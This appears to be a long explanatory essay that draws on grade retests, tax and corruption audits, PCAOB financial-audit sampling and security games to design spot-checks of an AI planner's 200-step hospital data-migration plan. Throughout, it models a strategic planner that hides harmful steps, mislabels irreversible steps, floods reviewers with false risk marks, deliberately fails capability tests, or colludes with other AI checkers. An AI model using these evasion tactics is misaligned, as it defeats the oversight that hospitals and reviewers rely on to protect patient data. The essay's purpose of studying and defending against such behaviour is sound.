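Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the worst penalty is a grade of zero. The teacher retests 17 percent of students who report 0.6 and 44 percent of those who report 0.9. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher retests only about 15 percent of the class, but every student with a true score below 0.5 gets too high a grade, which raises the average grade by 0.125. Meir and colleagues prove that this family of rules gives the best possible trade-off between retests and inflated grades among rules under which lying never benefits a student and honest students never lose marks.

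A hospital could decide how much of a plan to spot-check based on the permissions the plan needs. It could approve a plan without a spot-check if the plan only reads data, and check the most details in plans that claim they can safely erase the old storage. This is reasonable only if the hospital is willing to give read-only access to every planner, including a dishonest one, and if software enforces that limit.

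The rule also assumes that a retest reveals the exact score. When a retest is noisy, an honest student may score lower than they reported and look like a liar. Meir and colleagues therefore use scoring rules that penalize a report according to how far it is from the retest result, so students still do best by reporting the score they expect. They call the noisy problem much harder and don't claim their solutions are optimal.

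### Tax returns and village roads

Two large field experiments tested whether people respond to the threat of an audit. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning and did not audit the rest. The next year, the researchers randomly assigned people from both halves to three groups and told them in advance that their chance of an audit was zero, 50 or 100 percent.

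People reported more income of the kinds that only they could report if they had been audited the year before, and also if they had received a letter threatening an audit. An audit can also teach honest taxpayers the rules, so the effect of past audits may not be due to deterrence alone. The letters didn't teach the rules, so they are cleaner evidence of deterrence.

Audits mattered for only a small part of people's income. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the working paper, taxpayers concealed between 0.2 and 0.9 percent of income that someone else also reported to the authorities, but roughly 37 percent of income that only they reported. This self-reported income was about 5 percent of the total but accounted for 87 percent of the evasion that auditors detected. The researchers attribute the low overall rate of evasion more to outside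 reports than to honesty.

The software's list of commands that can delete data would serve as a similar outside report. The planner would know that a false statement about those commands would almost certainly be discovered, so the reviewer could use the random checks for claims that no software can verify.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken describes an experiment he ran on village road projects in Indonesia. It covered 608 villages, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. The government normally audited 4 percent of such projects, but in randomly chosen villages it announced that it would audit every project there. To measure missing spending, Olken compared what the villages said they had spent with engineers' independent estimates of the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road. The announcement reduced missing spending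 by about 8 percentage points, and the savings more than paid for the audits.

Olken also tried to get more villagers involved in monitoring, with little effect on average. The *Monitoring Corruption* working paper reports that their involvement reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A plausible reason is that workers know whether they were paid, while few people can tell how much gravel lies under a road. Adding reviewers to an AI plan may likewise help only with problems those reviewers can recognize.

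Even when auditors check every project, $p$ in the deterrence condition can be less than 1, because auditors can miss an inflated price and officials can ignore what auditors report. If auditors recognize 70 percent of thefts and officials punish half of those, $p$ is 35 percent.

### What an AI planner has to lose

Unlike village officials and taxpayers, an AI planner has no money or freedom to lose, so $L$ has to come from what the hospital or the planner's developer can do to it.

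The mildest response to finding a harmful step is to reject the plan. Suppose an honest plan would win approval, which is worth 1 to the planner, and a harmful step adds $G$ if it goes undetected. If the plan is rejected, the planner loses that 1, so a detection rate of 10 percent deters the planner only when $G$ is at most 1/9. If an honest plan would also fail, the planner loses nothing from rejection, so rejection has no deterrent effect. The same is true if the planner can resubmit immediately with the harmful step in a different place. After finding a harmful step, the hospital should read the next plan in full.

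Retraining allows much larger penalties, because a developer can subtract any number from the planner's reward. The planner doesn't have to understand the odds. If planting a step earns less on average than honesty, training should gradually make it rarer. But detection rates differ between kinds of step. Suppose the reviewer recognizes 95 percent of open deletions but only 10 percent of harmful changes to a retention period. If the reviewer checks 20 of 200 steps at random, the chance of catching a given retention change is 1 percent, so the penalty has to be at least 99 times the gain. A penalty of 20 times the gain would train the planner to replace open deletions with harmful retention changes.

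The hospital can also withdraw the planner and use another, in which case the planner loses all its future approvals. If each approval is worth as much as the gain from one harmful step, a 10 percent detection rate is enough to deter a planner that expects at least nine more approvals, but may not deter one that expects a newer model to replace it next month. The planner's developer could lose the contract in either case, so it has a lasting reason to prevent harmful steps even if the planner is indifferent.

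Heavy penalties are hard to use because a single bad step rarely shows whether the planner was fallible or strategic. If a fallible planner made four mistakes in every 200-step plan, the 70 percent reader would catch at least one in a quarter of its plans. If the hospital withdrew planners at the first discovery, it would withdraw this one after about four plans on average. The hospital would do better to withdraw a planner only for discoveries that are hard to explain as mistakes, such as a deletion the planner had expressly denied, and to investigate the planner's working notes before deciding.

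Announcing a rate can deter a planner only if it believes the announcement and weighs the odds. The Danish and Indonesian results are about people, and the studies of AI agents' reports didn't state any odds of detection. Researchers could test this directly by copying the Danish letters. They would give planners a task in which a hidden harmful step earns extra reward, state a penalty of three times that reward, and tell randomly chosen groups that the chance of detection is zero, 10, 40 or 100 percent. Planners that weigh the odds should cheat at 10 percent but not at 40, since cheating stops being worthwhile at 25 percent. Raising the stated penalty to 12 times the reward should then stop them at 10 percent too.

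If planners cheated equally often in every group, announcing the rate would give the hospital no protection beyond the 7 percent chance of catching the step. If none of them cheated, even when told that nobody would check, the result would be harder to interpret, because a planner may behave honestly only because it recognizes a test.

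## Financial audits: sampling statements that management prepared

Financial auditors have used samples for decades to check statements that a company's management prepared. Management decides how to group the details, so several thousand unpaid customer invoices may appear as one line, "accounts receivable: $10,000,000". An auditor from an outside firm chooses which underlying records to open, then gives an opinion on the statements as a whole. Like the hospital's reviewer, the auditor can't read everything and works from headings and records that the party being checked wrote.

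The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, allows some uncertainty because examining every record takes time and money. If a wrong conclusion would do too much harm to justify that uncertainty, the auditor has to examine every record.

### How much error an audit tolerates

A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the overall picture. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes this test from the US Supreme Court and requires auditors to turn it into a specific amount when they plan the audit.

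For each account, the auditor then sets a lower amount, the tolerable misstatement. If $700,000 is material for the company as a whole, the auditor might tolerate $500,000 of error in accounts receivable. The difference leaves room for errors in other accounts, since several immaterial errors could add up to a material one. *Clarified auditing standards*, from the Colombian accountants' institute INCP, notes that another set of US standards now calls this amount performance materiality.

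Many companies and auditors have treated misstatements below 5 percent as immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission described a company whose errors together overstated net income by 4 percent. Management and the auditor accepted the errors because no single item was off by more than 5 percent. The staff wrote that 5 percent can be a starting point but can't replace an analysis of the circumstances.

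A small misstatement can turn a loss into a profit, earn managers a bonus, or hide an illegal transaction or a breach of a loan's terms. If a loan requires a yearly profit of $10 million and the company earned $9.9 million, overstating profit by about 1 percent would hide the breach.

A fixed threshold also lets managers know how much they can misstate without being challenged. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then SEC chairman, on companies that "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling". The SEC's staff warned against assuming that small intentional misstatements are immaterial, because managers who adjust earnings on purpose presumably expect investors to care about the result. The staff also rejected the idea that one error can cancel another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, overstating its expenses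 by the same amount doesn't make the statements acceptable.

The bulletin gives the SEC staff's interpretation and isn't a formal rule, but Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts still supported it after 25 years. The PCAOB concedes, however, that auditors ordinarily can't design tests to detect small errors that matter only because of their circumstances. An auditor who follows the bulletin should recognize the importance of the $100,000 overstatement after finding it, but a sample designed to find $500,000 of error may well miss it.

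A hospital would have the same problem if it let planners omit from the top level any deletion affecting less than 5 percent of the records. A strategic planner could delete 4.9 percent, which might include the only scans of patients now in treatment. The top level should therefore list every irreversible deletion, however small.

### Sixty invoices out of $10 million

Auditors often choose invoices by monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar in an account the same chance of selection. Large invoices contain more dollars, so they are more likely to be sampled.

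Suppose the account totals $10,000,000, the tolerable misstatement is $500,000, and the auditor expects no errors. If exactly $500,000 is false, each randomly chosen dollar has a 5 percent chance of being a false one. The chance that $n$ chosen dollars all miss is $0.95^n$, or roughly $e^{-0.05n}$. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, $0.05n$ has to be about 3.0, because $e^{-3.0} \approx 0.05$. The sample size is therefore

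$$n = \frac{3.0 \times 10{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} = 60,$$

and the sampling interval is $10{,}000{,}000 / 60$, or about $166,667. The selection works like this:

1. Software picks a random starting point between the first dollar and the 166,667th.
2. It adds up the invoices in order and selects the one that contains the starting dollar.
3. It then selects the invoice that contains every 166,667th dollar after that.
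4. The auditor checks each selected invoice against other evidence, such as the customer's own confirmation of the debt.

A $5,000 invoice has a 3 percent chance of selection, and a $50,000 invoice has a 30 percent chance. The software always selects invoices larger than the interval. If one of the largest invoices contains two or more of the chosen dollars, the auditor has fewer than 60 invoices to check.

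If a manager invents $500,000 of sales and splits them into 100 invoices of $5,000, this sample still has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The chance falls to about 26 percent if the manager invents only ten such invoices, worth $50,000 in total.

The hospital could sample its plan in the same way, using possible damage in place of dollars. Each of the ten irreversible steps could do 100 units of damage, and each of the 190 reversible steps could do 5, for a total of 1,950. With 20 selections, the interval is 97.5, so the sample is certain to include every irreversible step, while each reversible step has about a 5 percent chance of being selected.

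Sampling steps by estimated damage requires estimates that the planner can't influence. If the planner gets its harmful irreversible step counted as reversible, the reviewer has about a 5 percent chance of reading it, compared with 10 percent if every step had the same chance. Audit sampling has a similar weakness because auditors draw the sample from amounts that management recorded. A debt of $400,000 that management recorded as $1,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of being selected.

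### From one error to the whole account

Suppose one of the selected invoices shows $5,000 but the customer owes only $4,000. The invoice is overstated by 20 percent. Since it represents an interval of $166,667, the auditor projects an overstatement of

$$0.20 \times 166{,}667 \approx 33{,}333$$

for that part of the account. Errors in invoices larger than the interval count at their actual amount, because the auditor has checked all of those invoices.

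Projection is simpler if every item has the same chance of selection. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements. The auditor multiplies this by 20 to project an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole list.

The projected $33,333 is far below the tolerable $500,000, but the auditor still can't accept the account with 95 percent confidence. With no errors in the sample, the upper limit on the total misstatement would have been $3.0 \times 166{,}667$, exactly the tolerable amount. One error raises the factor from 3.0 to about 4.74. A common method counts only 20 percent of that increase, because the invoice was 20 percent wrong:

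$$(3.0 + 0.20 \times 1.74) \times 166{,}667 \approx 558{,}000.$$

The auditor now has to test more invoices or find other evidence. An auditor who expected a few errors would have started with a larger sample.

Projection assumes that the errors in the sample resemble those outside it. This is reasonable if a careless clerk mistyped some prices, but much less so if a manager forged one invoice to reach a sales target. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to consider the cause of an error as well as its size, and fraud ordinarily calls for a broader investigation than a mistake does.

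Similarly, a hospital reviewer who finds one swapped date in 20 random steps can estimate that the 200-step plan contains about ten. If the reviewer instead finds a deletion that the planner had denied, there may be no others like it, but the reviewer has reason to doubt everything else the planner wrote.

### Errors, fraud and surprise

The PCAOB's *AS 2401* distinguishes fraud from error by intent, which is also the difference between an AI planner that deliberately misleads its reviewer and one that makes mistakes. According to the standard, procedures that work well for finding errors may fail to find fraud. Managers can forge shipping documents or persuade a customer to confirm a false debt, and auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in authentication.

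People who defraud their employers usually try to conceal it. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners based on a survey of its members, covers 2,402 cases. Offenders created false physical documents in 39 percent of them, and 11 percent involved no concealment.

Auditors can make concealment harder by being unpredictable. The PCAOB suggests counting cash without warning, visiting warehouses on unexpected dates, or counting the stock at every location on the same day. Simultaneous counts prevent a manager from moving goods between warehouses ahead of the auditor. The PCAOB also suggests examining how goods are stacked, since boxes may be arranged in a hollow square.

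Auditors also look for suspicious journal entries, the records that add amounts to accounts or move them between accounts. Management can use such entries to override the company's normal controls. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) lists some warning signs:

- The entry involves an account that the company seldom uses.
- The person who made it doesn't usually make journal entries.
- It appears at the end of the reporting period with little or no explanation.
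- It contains round numbers.

The auditor examines evidence for the selected entries and shouldn't rely on management's explanation alone. But a dishonest manager can also read the published warning signs, choose an amount of $98,417 and write a plausible explanation. Auditors who search only for those signs may therefore miss the more careful offenders, so they have reason to select some entries in other ways. PCAOB staff also report many deficiencies in this work. For example, some auditors tested none of the entries that met their own criteria for suspicion.

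The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for use outside the United States as well. IAASB (2025) announced a revised fraud standard, ISA 240, that emphasizes a "fraud lens" in risk assessment and requires auditors to be more open about fraud in their reports. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to an IAASB (2025) fact sheet.

Fraud can also undermine the calculation of how large a sample needs to be. In an appendix to its sampling standard, the PCAOB gives a model in which the risk of missing a material misstatement is the product of four risks: that the misstatement could arise, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's comparisons of totals and trends miss it, and that the sample misses it. For example,

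$$1 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.33 \approx 0.05.$$

The other safeguards probably catch most misstatements, so the auditor can accept a 33 percent chance that the sample misses one. In the receivables example, this reduces the sample from 60 invoices to about 22.

The PCAOB cautions that this isn't a complete formula. Multiplying the risks makes sense if each safeguard fails independently, but a manager who overrides the controls can also prepare a convincing explanation for an odd trend. If both of those safeguards fail, the chance of missing the fraud is 33 percent rather than 5 percent. A hospital that reduced its spot-checks because a program and an independent summary had found nothing would run the same risk if a strategic planner knew how to get past both.

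### What management left out

An auditor who samples recorded invoices can't find one that management never recorded. Suppose a supplier delivers $300,000 of equipment on December 20, and management leaves the invoice out of the year's accounts to make the company's debts look smaller. The auditor could check every recorded invoice and find nothing wrong.

The PCAOB tells auditors to draw such samples from a source that includes the missing items. For unrecorded debts, the auditor can look at payments the company made after the end of the year:

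1. The auditor obtains a list of payments from January and February.
2. A payment of $300,000 to the equipment supplier appears on January 25.
3. The supplier's invoice and delivery note show that the equipment arrived on December 20.
4. The auditor looks for the debt in the December accounts and finds that it is missing.

To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start with shipping documents and check whether each delivery appears in the sales records. Auditors call this tracing. To test whether a recorded sale took place, the auditor can start with the record and look for the delivery, which is called vouching. Both are necessary because management may invent some items and leave out others.

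Tracing also depends on a complete source. If the company delays the January payment or makes it from a bank account the auditor doesn't know about, the debt won't appear on the list. The auditor can ask the supplier directly, but only if the auditor knows the supplier exists. Before selecting journal entries, auditors have to test whether the company's list of them is complete, and PCAOB staff report that some don't.

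The hospital can trace the same way, starting from its old storage instead of the plan. The storage system lists every file it holds, and software looks for the step that copies each one. This would reveal the scans that step 31 leaves out, without a reviewer having to read steps 31 and 147 together.

After the move, the hospital could also check each deletion in the storage system's own record against the approved plan. This would reveal any extra deletions by the agent, though perhaps too late to save the scans.

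### How frauds come to light

Tips revealed far more of the frauds in the ACFE survey than external audits did.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| By accident | 4% |
| External audit | 2% |

External auditors audited the financial statements of 83 percent of the victims, so a lack of external audits doesn't explain this. More than half of the tips came from employees, 21 percent from customers and 11 percent from vendors.

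The 2 percent figure doesn't measure how often external auditors miss a fraud they should have found. Only 6 percent of the cases involved false financial statements, while 90 percent involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets. The median loss was $104,000, which is too small to count as material in many audits. In the 37 cases that external audits detected, according to ACFE's detailed table, the median loss was $334,000, as one would expect if auditors concentrate on large amounts.

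The survey has other limits. ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and could use only 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who committed the fraud. The survey therefore excludes frauds that nobody discovered and those that fear of an audit prevented. Only 2 percent of respondents were external auditors, so the sample may also miss cases that external auditors found and resolved with the client.

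In ACFE's data, organizations that used surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and discovered the fraud after 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for the others. The difference suggests that surprise audits work but doesn't establish it, because organizations that carry them out may also be better managed in other ways.

Tips work partly because many people see some of what an offender does. The hospital could give its staff, and any AI agents that carry out parts of the plan, a way to report problems without going through the planner. A radiologist who hears about the plan in time might notice that it shuts down storage she still uses. A tip would come too late if the only copy of a scan were already gone, and the typical fraud in the survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

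### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit pays the auditor, and an auditor who objects too often may lose the client. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more accurate after reforms that, among other changes, stopped factories from choosing or paying them. The pressure may be subtler in a financial audit, where an auditor who wants to keep the contract may accept a weak explanation without intending to hide anything. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that a loss of professional skepticism can make auditors less likely to detect fraud.

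Companies listed in the United States have some protection against this. The law makes an audit committee of independent board members, not management, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The PCAOB inspects auditors' work, and investors can sue over a bad audit. But the committee gets much of its information from management, and the company still provides the money. In the ACFE survey, organizations with an independent audit committee had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $125,000 for the others. The difference is small, and the committees may not be the cause.

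External audits uncovered a low share of frauds, but materiality thresholds and skilful concealment could also explain that, so it doesn't show how much the payment matters. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence that payment can bias an auditor. But it concerned pollution readings, which engineers could repeat, whereas accounts contain many estimates on which honest experts can disagree, such as how much customers will pay.

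Assigning financial auditors at random would reduce their dependence on the client, but a new auditor may need months to understand a large company. An AI checker can read a 200-step plan in minutes, so the hospital could randomly assign a different checker to each plan with little delay.

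## Dividing a fixed reading budget among the methods

The hospital's reviewer has time to read only 20 of the plan's 200 steps, however many AI checkers the hospital uses. The reviewer can choose the steps that could do the most damage, the steps the planner marks as uncertain, or a random sample. The best way to divide the 20 steps among these methods depends on whether the planner is strategic or fallible. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every bad step they read.

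### Where a strategic planner hides harm

Suppose the planner knows how likely the reviewer is to read each step. If step $i$ could do damage $d_i$ and the reviewer reads it with probability $p_i$, hiding harm there does expected damage of

$$d_i(1-p_i).$$

A strategic planner that can plant one harmful step does the most damage where this product is greatest. If the reviewer reads 20 steps at random, that is any irreversible step, with expected damage of $100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the reviewer reads all ten irreversible steps and ten random others, the planner has to settle for a reversible step, and the expected damage falls to

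$$5 \times \left(1 - \frac{10}{190}\right) \approx 4.7.$$

Police forces have a similar problem when they have more places to protect than officers. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses a defender who commits to a probability of guarding each target and an attacker who sees those probabilities before choosing where to strike. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on such a game to place checkpoints and dog patrols.

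The reviewer can find the best probabilities by equalizing the products. If one step has a higher product than the others, moving some reading time to it lowers the most damage the planner can do. This stops helping when every step has the same product $L$, so that $p_i = 1 - L/d_i$. The probabilities have to add up to 20 steps:

$$10\left(1-\frac{L}{100}\right) + 190\left(1-\frac{L}{5}\right) = 20, \quad \text{so } L = \frac{180}{38.1} \approx 4.72.$$

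The reviewer would read each irreversible step with probability 95.3 percent and each reversible one with probability 5.5 percent. The simpler rule of always reading the ten irreversible steps gives almost the same result, 4.74. In a plan with more varied stakes, steps that could do less damage than $L$ would get no reading time. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, use the term "attack set" for the targets that are equally attractive to the attacker.

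The gain from the best allocation depends on how much the steps differ in the damage they could do. In a numerical example in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), the best allocation reduces the defender's expected loss by about 80 percent compared with uniform coverage. At the hospital the reduction is 95 percent, but it would be zero if every step could do the same damage.

Nearly all of this reduction comes from the first half of the budget. Reading each irreversible step 95 percent of the time uses 9.5 steps of the budget on average and lowers the expected damage from 100 to 5. Reading the remaining 10.5 steps lowers it only to 4.72.

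The 190 reversible steps matter more if the planner can plant several harmful steps. Korzhyk and colleagues find that many of their results no longer hold when an attacker can strike more than one target. If the reviewer reads only the ten irreversible steps, the planner can make all 190 others harmful and do damage of 950. If the reviewer also reads ten random reversible steps and rejects the plan after finding one bad step, the planner does best with about 17 harmful steps. The reviewer then has a 38 percent chance of missing them all, and the expected damage is about 32.

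A reviewer who recognizes only 70 percent of bad steps leaves expected damage of 30 from a single irreversible step, even if they always read it. A second person who reads the same ten steps and errs independently would reduce this to 9. But if the second reading uses the rest of the budget, nobody checks the reversible steps.

### When the planner writes the labels

All of this depends on knowing which steps are irreversible. A planner that writes the labels can swap the label on its harmful step with the one on a harmless step, much as a manager might understate a debt to keep it out of an audit sample. The expected damage is then 94.7, which eliminates the gain.

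A program that labels steps by their commands restores the gain unless the planner gets past it. If the planner does so with probability $h$, the expected damage is about $4.7 + 90h$. This is lower than under uniform sampling unless $h$ is above 95 percent, so even a mediocre program is worth using.

Some software already combines both kinds of label. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit in which an agent can rate the risk of its own actions, and the software by default asks the user to confirm those rated high. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), newer versions add fixed rules for detecting dangerous commands, including catastrophic deletions. When the software combines several ratings, it uses the highest, so an agent can't lower the risk rating of a command that the rules have flagged.

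A planner could still exploit this by rating 100 harmless steps as high risk, so that the reviewer runs out of time. The hospital can prevent this by having the reviewer read the program's ten steps first and giving the planner's additions a fixed share of the remaining time.

### Letting a fallible planner mark its doubts

Suppose the fallible planner marks 20 steps as uncertain, and three of its four mistakes are among them. A reviewer who reads those 20 steps finds three mistakes, while one who reads 20 random steps finds 0.4 on average. If the planner is equally good at spotting doubtful steps whether or not they are reversible, reading the marked steps prevents about 29 of the 39 units of expected damage. Reading the ten irreversible steps and ten random others prevents 21.

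Real agents may be worse at judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent chance of success but succeeded 22 percent of the time. Their estimates were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs.

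These estimates concerned whole tasks, and an agent may be better or worse at judging individual steps. But an overconfident planner would probably mark too few steps if the hospital asked it to mark every step below some level of confidence. The hospital should instead ask for the 20 steps it thinks are most likely to contain a mistake.

Each mark should also give a reason. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated probability is of little use if the user can't tell whether it concerns the facts, the risk of an action or the reliability of the plan. A reviewer who sees "Not sure whether radiology still uses this storage" may be able to resolve the uncertainty without reading the step. Sun and colleagues propose a workflow in which an agent checks its plan for ambiguity before carrying it out, and asks the user about any important unresolved choice before starting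 work that depends on it.

A strategic planner would mark 20 harmless steps. A reviewer who read only those would leave damage of 100, compared with 90 if they ignored the marks and read at random.

### A mixed division

The reviewer can limit this risk by dividing the budget into three parts:

1. Read all ten steps that the program labels irreversible.
2. Read five of the reversible steps that the planner marked.
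3. Read five random steps from the rest.

With the fallible planner, reading the ten irreversible steps prevents expected damage of 20. Each marked reversible step has a 15 percent chance of containing a mistake, so reading five of them prevents another 3.75. Reading the random steps adds only about 0.14, because most of the mistakes are in steps the planner marked. The strategic planner's best remaining place for one harmful step is among the unmarked reversible steps.

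| Steps the reviewer reads | Damage left by the fallible planner, out of 39 | Damage from the strategic planner's one harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 35.1 | 90 |
| 20 marked | 9.8 | 100 |
| 10 irreversible, 10 random | 18.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 irreversible, 10 marked | 11.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 irreversible, 5 marked, 5 random | 15.1 | 4.9 |

The fourth row leaves the hospital exposed to many small harms, even though it looks better than the fifth. A strategic planner could make all the unmarked reversible steps harmful and do damage of up to 900. Five random checks reduce its maximum expected damage to about 60.

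The random checks also show whether the marks are useful. If the reviewer uses the mixed division for 50 similar plans, they read 250 marked steps and 250 random unmarked ones. If the marks are useful, the reviewer would find about 38 mistakes in the first group and one or two in the second. If mistakes are about equally common in both groups, the reviewer can stop using the marks.

The reviewer needs only a rough estimate of how likely the planner is to be strategic. Reading only the marked steps leads to less expected damage than the mixed division if that chance is below about 5 percent, even counting just one harmful step, and to more if it is above.

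Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, reach a similar conclusion about AI advice on medical treatment. A designer who doesn't know whether the AI shares the designer's goals decides which patient attributes it can use. Suppose 25 percent of patients need a treatment and the AI gets only an attribute that separates 1 percent of patients from the rest. A misaligned AI can then cause wrongful treatment of at most 1 percent of patients. Letting the AI influence the treatment of more patients improves the best case but worsens the worst case. The hospital faces the same tradeoff when it decides how many of the 20 reads can be chosen using the planner's marks.

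The right share can also vary with the stakes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular kinds of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if its knowledge or reach brings enough benefit, but that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. A reviewer can therefore use the planner's marks to help choose which reversible steps to read, and ignore the marks when deciding whether to read irreversible ones.

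### What a planner can't fake

The hospital might try to find out which kind of planner it has. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to set rules for an AI agent whose goals and abilities are both unknown. The agent makes a report, which can be a test result or a plan submitted for approval, and then acts under rules that depend on the report. The rules have to give the agent a reason both to report honestly and to act as instructed, because it could pretend to be weak and then use its full abilities. The hospital's software executes only the locked steps, which meets much of the second requirement.

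The central assumption is that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. A planner that can find mistakes in database plans can deliberately fail a test of that skill, but a planner without the skill can't pass. A pass therefore proves a minimum level of ability, while a failure proves very little. The assumption doesn't apply to goals, because a misaligned planner can claim to be aligned.

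In one example, the human sets a limit from 0 to 1 on how far an agent can go, and prefers a tighter limit for an agent with more biased goals. Suppose the right limit is 0.9 for a strong planner with a small bias and 0.6 for a weak planner with a large bias. The strong planner can earn the looser limit by passing a hard test, and the weak one can't do the same. The result is as good as if the human had known both planners' abilities and goals.

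Now suppose the strong planner is the more biased one, and the human would prefer a limit of 0.6 for it and 0.7 for the weak planner. The strong planner will fail the test on purpose to get 0.7. Bergemann and colleagues show that when bias rises with capability, testing does no better than setting one limit for every planner.

The hospital should never reward a planner for appearing less capable. If it read fewer steps when a planner said it couldn't tell which were irreversible, a strategic planner would say this even if it could. The hospital could test planners on old plans with planted mistakes and, for those that pass, spend more of its reading on the steps they mark. But a strategic planner can pass the test and then mark harmless steps in a real plan. Unless the hospital has reason to think that more capable planners are also more trustworthy, it should split its reading among the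 methods in the same way for every planner.

Bergemann and colleagues also show how agents' reports can discipline one another. Their two-agent example can describe two AI checkers that examine the same step. Half the time the step is sound and neither sees a warning sign. Otherwise exactly one of them does. The hospital scores each checker's report against the other's:

| Checker's report | Other reports no warning | Other reports a warning |
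|---|---|---|
| No warning | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Warning | 1 | −1 |

A checker that sees a warning knows the other doesn't. If the other is honest, the checker that sees the warning earns 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. A checker that sees nothing thinks there is a two in three chance that the other sees nothing either. It earns an average of 5/9 by saying it sees nothing and 1/3 by inventing a warning. Large enough rewards of this kind can outweigh whatever else the checkers want.

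The hospital would have to know what each checker expects the other to see, which is a demanding requirement. Collusion is also a danger, and Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work. Two checkers that always report no warning earn 7/9 each, more than the 2/3 that honest checkers average. Copies of the same model might both adopt this strategy, although each could then earn more by reporting a false warning.

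### After the reviewer finds a bad step

Bergemann and colleagues' model is static, and they leave open how to change the rules in response to an agent's past actions. The hospital needs to decide in advance how the reviewer should respond to a bad step, because a reviewer under time pressure may be tempted to correct it and approve the rest. A strategic planner could plant an obvious small mistake to encourage this. The reviewer should therefore read all 20 steps, even after finding a bad one.

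The significance of a bad step depends partly on why the reviewer opened it. An honest planner's marks should lead the reviewer to mistakes such as a swapped date, so the planner can correct a mistake found in a marked step and resubmit. A bad step among the five chosen at random is more worrying. If the fallible planner has left only one mistake among its 180 unmarked steps, five random reads will find it less than 3 percent of the time. If a strategic planner has planted 30 small harms there, they will find at least one about 60 percent of the time. A reviewer who thought there was a 5 percent chance of facing that strategic planner rather than the fallible one should raise it to about 53 percent after finding a bad step this way. The planner could also be honest but bad at marking the steps that matter, so the reviewer should also look at what the step does.

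**Widening the sample** helps show whether the problem is isolated. If 29 more harmful steps remain among the 175 unread ones, another 20 random reads have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. If they find none, the plan probably doesn't contain many more harmful steps. The extra reads give little evidence about whether the planner put the first harmful step there on purpose, and they could easily miss another if only one remains.

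Rejecting the plan is the right response when a step has an irreversible effect that the planner had denied, or when the wider sample finds more bad steps. Correcting only the steps the reviewer found would leave the others in place. As with any amended plan, the hospital should lock the new version and draw a new sample.

**Reopening earlier approvals** makes sense if the finding undermines the reason for them. A false denial does, and so does a harmful command that the program had labelled reversible, but an isolated typing error does not. Suppose the hospital has approved 49 earlier plans of the same size from this planner. If the reviewer read 20 steps of each, 8,820 steps remain unread, and reading them would take as long as 441 ordinary reviews.

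The hospital should start with plans the agent hasn't finished carrying out, and pause their irreversible steps. It should then move on to finished plans whose effects it can still reverse, for example because the old disks are still in the building. If the harmful step shortened a retention period, software can search every locked plan for the same command in seconds, and the reviewer can read the matches first.
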